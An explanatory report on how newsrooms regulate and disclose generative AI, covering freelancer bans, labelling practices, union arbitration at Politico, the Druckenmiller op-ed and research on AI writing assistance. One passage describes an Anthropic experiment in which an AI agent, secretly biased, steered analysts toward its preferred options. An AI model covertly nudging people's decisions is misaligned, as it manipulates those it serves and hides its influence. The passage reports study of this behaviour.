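On May 12, 2026, the New York Times emailed all its freelancers a reminder of its policy on generative AI, signed by the paper's standards editor. Pugliese published the text in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*. Freelancers must not submit anything that contains material "generated, modified or enhanced" by generative AI, or anything that they have put into an AI tool. A freelancer who asks ChatGPT to check a draft for errors therefore breaks the policy by submitting that draft, even if they change nothing afterwards.

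The policy document behind the email is just as broad. Dupré reports in *New York Times Issues Stern Warning to Its Freelance Writers About AI* that it forbids freelancers to use AI to "create, draft, guide, clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. It names chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, image generators, and search products such as Google's AI Overviews, which often appear above search results whether or not the user wants them. Freelancers may use AI for "high-level" brainstorming if they don't enter their material for the Times. They may also use AI tools they are reporting on if they get written approval first.

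Disclosing AI use doesn't make a piece acceptable under this rule. A freelancer who tells an editor that Claude tidied the grammar has admitted a breach. In the email, the paper specifies no penalty for AI use, but it reminds freelancers that their contracts require them to follow its ethics policy. A month earlier, the Times had cut ties with a freelancer who admitted using AI on a book review that turned out to contain plagiarism.

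Staff at the Times work under looser rules than freelancers, who may not use AI even to correct commas. The paper told Dupré that its in-house journalists have separate guidelines and a set of approved tools. By April 2025, according to the technology site eWeek, it was recommending AI to staff for summarising articles, brainstorming, analysing internal documents, and producing quizzes and social media posts. It did not allow them to use AI to draft or significantly revise an article.

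In the email, the Times tells freelancers that readers do not distinguish them from staff, and that it expects the same standards of both as far as possible. Pugliese concluded that freelancers must follow the same restrictions as staff, but their restrictions on AI are tighter, and the Times has not explained why. One plausible reason is that it has less control over the software freelancers use. Tess Jeffers, who heads newsroom AI at The Wall Street Journal, told CJR that corporate versions of AI tools protect the paper's journalism and intellectual property. A newspaper can give those tools to its staff but can't see what a freelancer has installed. That would better justify the ban on entering drafts into a chatbot than a ban on grammar help.

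The mistake that came just before the email also had little to do with freelancers. The Times's Canada bureau chief, a staff journalist, had attributed a quotation to the leader of Canada's Conservatives that was really an AI tool's summary of his views. CJR's *Erroneous AI* (2026) called the timing a bit strange. A Times spokesperson said the email was unrelated to recent events.

### Newsrooms that allow it with a label

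Advance Local, the newspaper group whose weather reports Pangram often flagged, tells readers that it uses AI to draft them. Tobitt (2025), in *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least partly AI generated*, quoted the note beneath a report on its Pennsylvania site PennLive: "Generative AI was used to produce an initial draft of this story". The note adds that PennLive staff reviewed and edited the draft, but only readers who reach the end of the report will see it. AP's old note on automated earnings stories also named the source of the data, which made it more useful in that respect.

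The newspaper chain McClatchy labels stories that come out of its "content scaling agent", a tool built on Anthropic's Claude. The tool takes a reporter's published story and produces new versions for particular audiences, including lists of key points. McClatchy requires the reporters who wrote the original to review the new version before publication. CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) found that the label differs from one paper to the next:

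- At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, it credits the reporting to the reporter by name and adds "Produced with AI assistance."
- At the Sacramento Bee, whose union contract covers AI, it names only an editor and says "story produced with AI assistance".
- On summaries, the Bee credits its staff in general and says "summary produced with AI assistance".

"AI assistance" understates this process. A reader might think a journalist wrote the piece with some help, when the model has rewritten the journalist's article. The phrase could equally describe a spelling check. PennLive is more exact because it tells readers who produced the draft.

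McClatchy's disclosure rule is easier to apply than Bloomberg's. Every story that comes from its AI tool carries a disclosure line, so nobody has to judge whether the use was significant. But because the rule covers only that tool, it doesn't apply to a reporter who pastes notes into ChatGPT at home.

The German tabloid Express goes further than either American company by reserving its "Klara Indernach" byline for mostly AI-generated articles. Its editors therefore don't have to decide case by case whether an article that a model mostly wrote can carry an ordinary byline.

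### Newsrooms that rely on human review

In three years, AP has moved from banning generative AI in publishable work to allowing it with review. In 2023, according to Barrett's *Standards around generative AI*, staff could experiment with ChatGPT but not use it for anything publishable, and they had to treat its output as "unvetted source material". A later update allowed experiments with Spanish translations, headlines and summaries, all of which had to start from an AP journalist's work and be edited by an AP journalist. According to America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*, AP thought translation could change a story considerably, and it decided to label the translations. It relied on editing as the safeguard for headlines and summaries.

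AP revised its guidelines again in July 2026. According to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026), AP journalists may now use AI for early research, translation, transcription, headlines, grammar and spelling, and summaries of documents and stories. AI may not replace original reporting, source and fact checking, or editorial judgement, and a journalist must review everything it produces.

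In a joint statement in June 2023, the Guardian's editor-in-chief and chief executive said that the paper would use AI editorially only where it contributes to original journalism, with human oversight and a senior editor's approval, according to Euronews (2023). Few other policies require a specific rank of editor to make that decision before publication. Reuters instead controls the software, through a committee under its editor-in-chief. The committee meets monthly to test whether the tools that staff are using or building meet the agency's standards, and it can shut one down if something goes wrong, the agency's head of product told CJR.

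Two Scandinavian publishers have less faith in detailed rules. Tav Klitgaard, chief executive of the Danish news outlet Zetland, prefers principles because lists of dos and don'ts soon go out of date. Martin Schori, former head of AI at the Swedish tabloid Aftonbladet, said the paper first trained all its journalists in prompting, then added tools for transcription, summaries and search. He thinks most readers don't care which tool did which task, but want to know who is responsible and whether a person makes the bigger decisions, such as what to cover. His evidence is that Aftonbladet's chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions without a single email about it. But people who use a chatbot already know they are talking to software, so the lack of emails is weak evidence of how readers feel about unlabelled articles.

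Reviewers also catch some faults more easily than others. A journalist who compares a summary with the article can spot a wrong date but may not notice a slant that the software introduced. CNTI (2026), an American research centre on news and technology, drew on three studies of 97 newsroom policies and found that they deal mostly with what AI produces and seldom with the tools themselves. It gives the example of translation software that renders doctors as men and nurses as women. AP has Spanish-language staff who can correct that, but a small paper that buys a translation tool because it has no Spanish speaker can't review the translations.

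### Three cases

The differences between newsrooms' rules are easiest to see when several of them are applied to the same work. Suppose a model writes tomorrow's forecast from weather data, another adds a three-line summary above a human-written article, and a reporter gives a model notes on a library vote to turn into an article.

| Rule | Weather report | Summary above an article | Notes turned into copy |
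|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, freelancers (May 2026) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| New York Times, staff (by April 2025) | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Axios (July 2026) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Bloomberg (July 2026) | Forbidden | Label if "significant" | Unclear |
| AP (July 2026) | Not among the listed uses | Allowed after review | Not among the listed uses |
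| The Guardian (June 2023) | Needs a senior editor's approval | Needs a senior editor's approval | Needs a senior editor's approval |

The weather report is the simplest case. The model wrote nearly all of it, so any newsroom that permits such reports and has a disclosure rule should label them, whether the rule covers "significant" use, "substantial" use or any use. Advance labels its AI-written weather reports.

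Whether the summary counts as substantial AI use depends on whether the editor measures it against the whole article or on its own. Three lines are a small part of a 700-word article, but the model wrote every word of the summary, and a reader in a hurry may read nothing else. Rappler and the Sacramento Bee label their summaries. A newsroom with a "significant use" rule could leave the label off without clearly breaking the rule. Measuring the summary on its own seems better, since an error in those three lines would mislead more readers than one in the twelfth paragraph.

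Newsrooms disagree most about whether AI may turn a reporter's notes into copy. Cleveland's Plain Dealer routinely uses it this way, while the rules at Axios and the Times forbid it. Bloomberg's phrase "from scratch" is ambiguous here, because the story draws on the reporter's own interviews but no sentence of it existed before the model wrote one.

Requiring disclosure of any AI use would remove these doubts, but it would also put a label on every article that had gone through an AI spelling check. None of the rules in the table requires this. Under a total ban, editors don't have to decide what to label, but a reporter who has broken the ban can't tell readers about the AI use without also admitting the violation to an editor.

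### Unions and contracts

Managers can change a newsroom policy whenever they like, and they decide whether they have followed it. But under a union contract, the union can take a dispute to arbitration, where an outsider hears both sides and rules. Journalists at Politico were among the first in the United States to take a dispute over AI to arbitration.

The union's contract with Politico, which members ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before it introduces an AI tool that would materially affect their jobs or could lead to layoffs. It also requires AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and to have human oversight. The union objected to two products. "Live Summaries" posted AI-generated coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate prominently on the homepage. "Report-Builder" produced 500-word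 policy reports for paying subscribers, with citations to journalists' articles.

In November 2025 the arbitrator found that Politico had broken the contract with both the live summaries and the reports. Nobody had edited the summaries, which contained factual errors that Politico did not correct, and the reports contained "glaring errors", according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). NewsGuild was on the winning side, though its account quotes the decision. Talking Biz News reported that the union had also alleged that Politico quietly deleted mistakes from the summaries instead of issuing corrections, and that one summary used "criminal migrants", a phrase the newsroom's stylebook bars. Politico's chief executive and its editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision, that the company had to adapt quickly and that it did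 not plan to be left behind. Ponsford (2025) printed their message in full in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*.

After months of further talks, Politico agreed in May 2026 to shut down Report-Builder, as NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* announced. It also agreed not to revive Live Summaries, according to UCWGA's *Journalists Shut Down AI Slop at POLITICO*. The agreement came some 21 months after the convention. The contract terms at issue covered notice, bargaining and human oversight but did not require labels, so Politico could comply with them without telling readers it used AI.

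Reporters at McClatchy's Sacramento Bee withhold their bylines from stories that the company's AI tool has reworked. Ariane Lange, a reporter and union officer, told CJR that the staff don't approve of using the tool this way and don't want readers to think they do. Lange interviews the families of people killed in traffic and objects to a chatbot turning their accounts into five takeaways. Kathy Vetter, a McClatchy executive, has said that the company will put reporters' names on such stories unless a contract prevents it. Reporters at a training session recalled her saying that it hurt her heart to let AI have the credit.

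So readers of McClatchy papers can get different information about stories made with the same tool because of a labor contract. Even where reporters may refuse to put their names on AI versions, they can have reasons to agree. Bryan Clark of the Idaho Statesman told CJR that his colleagues feared falling behind in page views, which their managers track, if they kept their names off AI versions. By April 2026 unions at several McClatchy papers had filed grievances, arguing that the company should have given notice of a major technological change.

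The union at the Times has asked the paper to disclose AI use and to let reporters remove their bylines from pieces on which AI was used without their knowledge. In April 2026 management rejected or altered most of the union's AI proposals, including one requiring human oversight of all AI use, although the paper's principles already require human guidance and review. Staff at the investigative nonprofit ProPublica held a one-day strike that month, partly over AI. Unions at CBS and the Vermont site VTDigger have won contract terms on AI. So has the union at Time magazine, where journalists ratified a three-year contract in May, according to NewsGuild of NY (2026).

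Managers at the Times and ProPublica say AI is changing too fast for a contract that lasts several years. AP's history partly supports them, because a three-year contract signed in 2023 and based on AP's rules at the time would have locked in a ban that AP soon relaxed. But AP has kept human review in every revision of its rules, so the speed of change is a poor reason to leave that promise out of a contract.

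Union contracts also cover only a minority of journalists. About one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by CJR. Freelancers must accept the Times's AI policy to work for the paper.

### Do newsrooms follow their rules?

Russell and colleagues found a low rate of disclosure, but this is weak evidence about whether newsrooms follow their own rules, because most of the newspapers they checked had no public policy, though some may have had internal ones. Navaroli, who advised CJR on its guide, notes that newsrooms often keep a short policy for the public and more detailed rules for employees, so outsiders can't always tell whether an unlabelled article broke a rule.

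The Times is a better test because it had already barred staff from drafting articles with AI when the researchers collected their sample in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged 1.8% of its news articles. Some of those flags may come from light editing, which the reported staff rules don't clearly forbid, or from quotations that were already AI-written when the paper received them. So the share of articles that broke the drafting ban could be well below 1.8%, although detectors also miss some AI text.

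Arbitration has produced firmer evidence, because the Politico arbitrator could examine how the company had used its tools. The breach was a management decision to launch two products without an editor, and no rule about what reporters disclose would have prevented it. At the Sacramento Bee, reporters checked an AI version of their own story, as McClatchy's review rule required, but missed an error. The paper then changed the line without a correction, which CJR called an apparent breach of company policy.

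Newsrooms mostly punish AI use when something else has gone wrong. The Wisconsin State Journal fired a reporter whose story included a business owner and a quotation that AI had invented, and the technology site Ars Technica fired a writer over a fabricated quotation. The freelancer whom the Times dropped had published plagiarized text. A reporter who publishes an accurate AI-written article without disclosing it runs much less risk, because no source will complain. To enforce a labelling rule, a newsroom has to look for unlabelled AI text in articles that contain no mistakes.

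Many journalists may also be unsure what their rules require. After the plagiarised book review, the Times union wrote to management that staff were told to use AI "ethically" but got little guidance on what that meant. Reuters requires everyone to take refresher training on AI each year, and the Journal has found live demonstrations more effective than a list of requirements. Klitgaard trusts Zetland's newsroom culture. He told CJR of the company's written AI policy, "I doubt anyone ever looks at it."

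## Must a guest writer disclose that AI wrote an opinion piece?

Few opinion pages seem to ask guest writers to tell readers about AI use. Most of the pages with a known rule forbid AI-generated text, while The Wall Street Journal accepts it without a label. Newspapers have less control over guest writers than over their own staff. Unlike news stories, guest essays, or op-eds, are read to learn what a particular person thinks. Russell and colleagues found that Pangram flagged opinion pieces far more often than news articles.

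### The Druckenmiller op-ed

On August 24, 2026, the Journal published "Let the Bond Market Speak" by the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller. He criticised Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for having the government buy back its long-term bonds to lower yields, the returns investors get for holding them. The public criticism was itself news because the two men had worked together under the financier George Soros, and the press often calls Druckenmiller Bessent's mentor.

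Readers of Druckenmiller's op-ed soon noticed lines such as "This wasn't liquidity management, it was price management", and the economist Claudia Sahm posted a Pangram result that attributed the entire text to AI. When a reporter asked Druckenmiller whether he had used AI, he answered "of course I used AI", according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He said he now wrote everything with AI "for the same reason I use a calculator when I do math problems". He denied that it had written "the whole thing" and said he had rejected many of its suggestions. He couldn't see why any of this was relevant, saying "My name is on the piece. It's my message."

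Paul Gigot, who edits the Journal's editorial page, defended Druckenmiller. Gigot said the paper asks "whether what we publish from contributors reflects an author's original argument", and whether the author has the standing and credibility to make it. He had known Druckenmiller for years and thought nobody could doubt that the opinion was genuine. Neither of Gigot's conditions concerns who wrote the words. Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, reported that the Journal said Druckenmiller had broken none of its policies, and that it did not tell readers about the AI either at publication or after he confirmed using it.

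Gigot's own staff may not do what Druckenmiller did. In a follow-up column, quoted at length in Roush's (2026) *Much ado about artificial intelligence*, Gigot wrote that everything he and his colleagues write must be original work, with no AI drafting. He said readers need to know that the staff aren't handing over their ideas or prose to a machine. He argued that outside contributors are different because they aren't professional writers and readers value them for their expertise. That explains why he holds guests to a lower standard of prose, but not why readers need to know whether a staff columnist used AI and don't need to know whether a guest on the same page did.

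The op-ed's critics mostly wanted a label. The technology investor Jason Calacanis called it "unforgivable" that the article did not clearly disclose AI use in its first sentence. Alex Mahadevan, who runs Poynter's media literacy project, told Nover that the Journal should at least have disclosed the AI use, because audiences want to know whether a person wrote what they are reading or it came "straight out of a chatbot". LoGiurato (2026) reports in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon* that some of the Journal's newsroom staff, who work under different rules from the opinion page, also raised concerns about the precedent, as did their union.

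Many people in finance cared more about what Druckenmiller had said than about his use of AI. Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* reported that Sahm called it "the sickest burn of 2026", joking that Druckenmiller hadn't wasted his own time explaining why Bessent was wrong.

His comparison with a calculator persuaded fewer people. Susie Banikarim, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Slippery Slop*, did not blame him for using AI, since he probably assumed an editor would object if it were a problem. But she pointed out that a calculator does one defined task and can't decide which assumptions go into a financial model. A sum also has only one right answer, while two people who draft an op-ed from the same opinion will choose different evidence and make claims of different strength.

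### The Financial Times column

Earlier that month, the Financial Times had treated a guest writer very differently. Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann had published a column about President Trump's tariffs, and readers questioned whether AI had written it. The paper then stated in a note at the top that AI had condensed a longer draft before the column reached the FT, and that the FT's editorial code prohibits using AI in the writing process.

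Tofel doubts that such a rule makes sense when the writer is only shortening his own work. He points out that Microsoft Word has flagged people's sentences for years, and nobody thinks a writer should have to ignore it. But writers usually fix the sentences Word flags themselves, whereas a model that condenses a whole column may drop an argument. A careful writer can compare the two versions and restore what matters, so Tofel is probably right that the rule is too strict. The FT didn't say in its note whether Hausmann made that comparison.

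Hausmann seems to have used AI less than Druckenmiller did, but only Hausmann was publicly reprimanded by his newspaper. Dhawan (2026) argued in a Fortune commentary that AI writing is a career-ending scandal for other people but not for billionaires. Santiago Schnell's case gives that some support. *Feels like thinking* (Requarth, 2026) reports that Schnell, the Dartmouth provost, whose Washington Post essay Pangram had flagged, resigned after a university investigation. But the allegations against him also covered scholarly work, for which a university has its own standards. The difference in rules explains the two newspaper cases more simply than the difference in wealth does, since the FT had banned AI in writing and the Journal had no such ban for guests.

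### What opinion pages ask of guest writers

The New York Times prohibits AI in "developing and drafting guest essays", Albergotti reported. "Developing" could cover even the early brainstorming that the paper's May 2026 rules for freelancers allow. *New York Times Opinion Guest Essays* says a guest essay should make its argument "in the author's voice", so the paper has reason to care about wording as well as ideas.

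The Washington Post requires guest writers to confirm that their submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". Taken literally, "editing software" includes a word processor's spelling checker, so very few contributors could truthfully confirm this. The wording clearly rules out the way Schnell said he used ChatGPT. But because it also rules out spelling checkers, contributors could easily treat it as a formality, and they would be less likely to sign a narrower statement without thinking.

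It's hard to tell whether the attestation deters anyone. Pangram flagged guest essays in both the Post and the Journal, which has no comparable rule. Semafor's counts can't be used to compare the papers' rates without knowing how many essays each published.

Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers the news business, asked opinion editors at 24 prominent American newspapers whether they would follow the Journal. None of those who replied said yes, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*. That summary itself carries a disclosure that AI drafted it and people edited it. Its account of the replies includes these:

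- The Los Angeles Times lets contributors use AI for research and reporting but does not accept generated text.
- USA Today accepts no AI help beyond basic spelling and grammar checks.
- Chris Jones of the Chicago Tribune wants "human opinions, crafted and honed by humans".
- Helen Jung of The Oregonian objects to AI producing the argument or the draft, but thinks a ban on polishing would be hard to justify.

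The replies probably overstate how united the industry is, because editors who already accept AI-written op-eds had little reason to say so that week. Editors also described what they want, which may differ from what they publish. Megan Schrader said The Denver Post runs the letters and columns it receives through an AI detector made by Grammarly, but she has no doubt that some AI-written pieces have slipped into the paper unnoticed. Jung has tried detectors on submissions and doesn't find them especially reliable. The two-person team at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's former opinion section relied on "gut". The news site New York Focus ran 43 recent op-eds by New York politicians through Pangram, which flagged most of them as containing at least some AI text.

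Two smaller publications allow AI use under certain conditions. Diplomatic Courier, a magazine on international affairs, lets contributors use AI for a first draft, partly because many aren't native English speakers, but the final version must be in their own words. They may also use an AI proofreader if they make each correction in their own words. The Yale Review's *Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence* asks writers to note AI-generated material that appears prominently in a submission and to explain how they used it. Of all these rules, the Yale Review's comes closest to requiring disclosure. It also lets writers admit to using AI without losing the chance to be published.

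### The argument from ghostwriting

Gigot's main defence of Druckenmiller was that newspapers had accepted this kind of help for decades. Politicians and chief executives often sign op-eds that their aides or outside consultants drafted, and newspapers print them without saying so. "How different is that from using AI to streamline an essay?" Gigot asked. By this reasoning, the opinion belongs to the person who signs, because they approve the text and stand behind it, and readers don't need to be told about AI help any more than about an aide's. Gigot suspected that Druckenmiller's staff had helped with his earlier articles for the Journal.

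Joe Weisenthal, who co-hosts a Bloomberg podcast, made much the same argument. He recalled that prominent people used to publish op-eds "entirely written by some underling" without much controversy. He thinks the only lasting question will be whether the writing is good.

Jung's version of the argument is more appealing because it concerns fairness. Newspapers already publish op-eds that communications staff wrote or heavily edited for executives and officials. A retired teacher who wants to oppose a library closing has no press office, and AI gives her some of the help that a mayor gets from an aide. Gigot's version is less useful to her because he asks whether an author has standing and credibility, and the people with the most standing are usually those who could already afford a ghostwriter.

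Critics of the ghostwriting argument say that a ghostwriter is a person and a model isn't, that newspapers should have been disclosing ghostwriters all along, and that handing over the drafting may change the opinion.

### A person who can be questioned

A speechwriter can ask a client what he means, warn him that a figure looks wrong, or refuse to write something false. If the article contains an error, an editor can call the speechwriter and ask where the claim came from. In *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed*, Spiers argues that Gigot treated the complaint as an objection to any editorial help. Her own contract with the Times's opinion section bans AI for any aspect of her columns. She thinks a model lacks what makes a human editor useful, such as a sense of how a reader will feel or what might harm a source.

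Some of her claims about what models can't do are already out of date. She says they cannot reason, which is hard to maintain after AI produced proofs of major open problems in mathematics this autumn. The point about responsibility doesn't depend on how clever the model is. A model can explain a sentence if asked, but it has no reputation to lose and nobody can fire it.

This difference matters more to editors than to readers. Readers of a ghostwritten op-ed don't know who the ghostwriter is, so they can't question that person either. They can hold only the signer responsible, and Druckenmiller accepted responsibility for his article without hesitation. The reply is a good reason for editors to check the facts in an AI-written op-ed more closely, but a weak argument for telling readers about AI while keeping quiet about aides.

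### Should newspapers disclose ghostwriters too?

If using AI is no different from using a ghostwriter, newspapers should treat the two alike, but they could do that by disclosing both. Semafor's *The AI writing taboo begins to fade following WSJ op-ed* (2026) argues that many ghostwritten op-eds by famous people are already bland, so AI merely replaces "one form of slop with another". It still concludes that papers like The Wall Street Journal should disclose substantive AI use.

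Tofel generally wants publications to disclose help from both people and AI, but he makes an exception for op-eds. He thinks readers roughly understand that presidents and chief executives don't write their own, which makes disclosure "less compelling", even when AI wrote the piece. Instead, he says editors must know "who or what has done the writing" and make sure that the signer stands behind every word. He therefore thinks the Journal was mostly right to defend what it published.

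Kennedy, who writes the blog Media Nation, quotes this passage in *AI commentaries are an abomination* but would have newspapers disclose when a ghostwriter or AI wrote a chief executive's op-ed. He thinks disclosure is fair to readers. He also expects it to weaken the op-ed's argument, and thinks it should if the executive couldn't be bothered to write the piece. He accepts uncredited speechwriting because someone who has to deliver a speech will probably engage with its content, whereas someone who signs an op-ed may barely read it.

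The two disagree mainly about what readers already assume, and neither offers evidence on that. Tofel's assumption is reasonable for a president but less so for an investor, a psychotherapist or a university provost, whom many people would expect to write their own articles. Even readers who suspect that an aide helped may assume the aide interviewed the signer, which would be wrong if a model wrote the piece from a few lines of instruction.

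Tofel's exception also depends on editors doing their part, which the Journal's don't seem to have done. Gigot only suspected that Druckenmiller had help with earlier pieces, so he apparently hadn't asked who wrote them. He was also doubtful about asking contributors to disclose AI use, and wondered whether editors would have to interrogate each of them about exactly how they used a chatbot, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. But a newspaper can ask everyone the same short question on a submission form, as the Post does. Some contributors will lie, but Druckenmiller told the first reporter who asked.

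Kennedy's second reason creates a problem for his proposal, because a label meant to make an op-ed less convincing gives writers a motive to hide their use of AI. His appeal to fairness is stronger, because readers must know that a writer had help before they can judge how much it matters.

### Does the drafting change the opinion?

Spiers disputes the ghostwriting argument's assumption that an opinion stays the same whoever drafts it. She argues that people work out complex ideas by putting them into words, so a writer who hands the wording to AI also hands over "the architecture of an argument". Kennedy similarly says that he doesn't let AI write for him because writing is how he thinks.

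Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this claim in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Across three studies, 2,939 people in the UK wrote short political opinion pieces with and without AI. In two of the studies, 11,091 other people read the pieces without knowing that AI was involved.

The main study had 1,501 writers. Each received three political propositions, for example that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible, and did the following for each one:

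1. The writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100.
2. They listed at least two reasons for their view.
3. They wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
4. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT received either the rating, the reasons or the full paragraph, and wrote a paragraph from it.
5. The writer edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then chose which version they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

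Writers edited the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases, and most of the edits were minor. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases. Convenience probably doesn't explain this, because they had already written their own paragraph. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better.

The AI versions gave readers a different impression of the writers. On scales from 0 to 100, the writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions, 7.8 points more confident and 23.4 points more informative than in their own paragraphs. They also seemed less angry. The comparison left out cases where a writer preferred their own version, so it covered only texts that the writers might have been willing to send.

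Most writers were happy to seem clearer or better informed, but not more extreme. On average, they rated the acceptability of seeming more extreme at 35 out of 100. Yet they approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme to readers. In a second study, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no detectable effect on how often people edited the AI text or preferred it to their own.

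Changing the model's output worked better than warning the writer. A written instruction to preserve the writer's position made no reliable difference. The researchers then had the model produce several versions and used software trained on readers' ratings to pick the one closest to the writer's own position. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but writers preferred the AI version in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. People like to seem confident and clear, and the selected paragraphs made writers seem less so than ordinary AI versions did.

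The AI versions also influenced readers more. In a further study, they moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further than the human paragraphs did. In another, readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's writer, and gave 1.6 pence more when they had read an AI version. Both effects were largest where AI had most changed how the writer came across. Where it had changed little, the AI versions were no more persuasive than the human ones. Readers saw no labels, so these experiments didn't test the effect of disclosure.

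A shift of 4.5 points makes an opinion seem stronger without turning an opponent of compulsory vaccination into a supporter. The strength of a claim can matter a good deal in an op-ed. Druckenmiller's article said that governments defending prices against fundamentals "always lose". "Usually lose" would have been a weaker claim and easier to defend. Readers can't tell whether "always" came from him or from the model.

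The study also doesn't show which version was closer to what the writers really thought, because it measured how they came across, not whether they changed their minds. Many of the writers said the AI version was more accurate, and that may be true for people who write timidly about things they feel strongly about. But that explanation doesn't fit well with the writers' dislike of seeming more extreme.

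### How far the findings apply to a public figure

Druckenmiller was writing under his own name about a subject he has worked on for decades, and he had a reputation to protect, whereas the participants had random topics and faced no consequences. Röttger and colleagues note that people with more at stake may check and edit AI text more carefully, and Druckenmiller said he rejected many suggestions.

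AI also had less effect on people who already wrote confidently. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed among the least confident gained 18.3 points from AI, while those near the top gained 2.6. An investor used to forecasting the bond market for others probably belongs in the second group. The true effect on confident writers may be somewhat larger than 2.6 points, because each paragraph had only about ten readers. Some paragraphs will have scored high partly by chance, which wouldn't have raised the scores of their AI versions.

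The effect also depended on how much the writer gave the model. AI changed readers' impressions by about 10 points, averaged over 20 of the qualities they rated, when it had only a rating or a list of reasons. When it had the writer's full paragraph, the change was 6.0 points if the writer asked it to "improve" the text and 4.8 if the writer asked it to "rewrite" the text. Hausmann's use was closest to rewriting, although the models in the experiment had instructions to keep the length the same. So the FT may have reprimanded a writer for one of the less distorting uses of AI. Druckenmiller's case is harder to place because he hasn't said whether he gave the model a full draft or a few points.

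Röttger and colleagues didn't test human ghostwriters. An experienced speechwriter would probably make most clients seem more confident and better informed too, perhaps more than AI does. The study supports the claim that drafting can change how an opinion comes across, but it doesn't show that AI changes it more than an aide would. On this evidence alone, Kennedy's demand to disclose both AI and human ghostwriting is easier to defend than a rule aimed only at AI.

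AI may still differ from aides in its combined effect on many writers. The three models never pushed readers' impressions in significantly opposite directions on any quality, and on most qualities the AI paragraphs came across as more alike than the human ones. Politicians who each have their own speechwriter will sound different from one another, and some of the speechwriters will tone them down. If those politicians all use a few similar models instead, the whole opinion page may become more confident and more uniform, even if the effect on any one essay is small, and an editor can't see this change by reading one submission at a time.

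### Can writers tell which ideas are their own?

Requarth points out that Druckenmiller and Schnell gave essentially the same defence: the ideas were theirs, whatever AI had done with the wording. Schnell said he developed the arguments, evaluated the evidence, determined the structure and decided what appeared in the final text. Requarth accepts that people sincerely believe such statements but doubts they can know whether the statements are true, because each of those tasks involves dozens of small choices that a model can influence.

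Requarth draws on an experiment by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in which trained data analysts had to recommend whether to continue an imaginary farming programme. They worked with an AI agent that secretly favoured one option on each of four decisions, such as whether to measure success by crop yield per acre or per dollar spent. The agent had instructions never to misrepresent results or hide data, so it could only argue for its preferred option. Without its influence, the analysts should have agreed with it about half the time. Requarth takes such research as a sign that people may not be able to tell which judgements are fully their own.

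The analysts were working with numbers, and the experimenters had deliberately biased the agent, so the result can't show how often an ordinary chatbot changes the argument of an op-ed. But a guest writer makes similar decisions. Someone writing about bond purchases must choose whether to begin with inflation or the national debt, and which objection to answer. If a model suggests a sensible choice and the writer agrees, it will feel like the writer's own.

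The vaccination experiment supports the same conclusion. Many writers said that the AI's paragraph expressed their opinion better than the one they wrote themselves, including some who had given the AI only a number between 0 and 100. A model given only a rating has to supply all the reasons. The writer's approval of the paragraph shows that they agree with those reasons, but not that they had thought of them.

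This weakens Gigot's test as a general rule. He could be confident about Druckenmiller because he had known him for years and was familiar with his views on markets long before the op-ed. Spiers, who disliked the article, also thought it expressed a view long held on Wall Street. With an unknown contributor, an editor has only the essay and the writer's assurance, which may be sincere but wrong.

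Editors could learn more by asking what the contributor gave the model than by asking whose ideas the essay contains. A writer may not know where an idea came from, but will usually remember whether they pasted in a finished draft, a list of points or a single sentence, and can often produce the original. In the experiment, that difference in input roughly halved the effect on readers' impressions. The answer would also fit in a line beneath the essay, where newspapers already identify the guest writer. For Hausmann's column, that line might have read, "The author used AI to shorten his own draft."

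## How have undisclosed AI-written articles come to light, and what followed?

Stanley Druckenmiller admitted to the first reporter who asked that he had used AI. Other undisclosed cases took more work to uncover, and in several the first clue had nothing to do with the writing. One editor noticed the wrong name on an invoice. Another found that a doctor had never spoken to the freelancer who claimed to have interviewed him.

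Charlotte Tobitt keeps a running list of such cases, *AI in journalism* (2026), for Press Gazette, a British trade publication about the news business. In April 2026, the list had twelve entries, the oldest about CNET's AI-written explainers. Some involve invented authors, others real writers who broke a publication's rules, and a few involve publishers that automated their own articles.

### Invoices in the wrong name

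In May 2025 the technology magazine Wired published a feature about couples who held weddings in online games such as Minecraft. A freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard had submitted it and answered the editors' notes promptly. In the days after publication, she couldn't supply the details that Wired's payment system needed and insisted on being paid by PayPal or cheque. A suspicious editor ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a human. Wired then examined the story more closely and concluded that AI had fabricated it, as Tobitt reported in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*. The magazine admitted that it had skipped the full fact-check and senior edit that new contributors should generally get.

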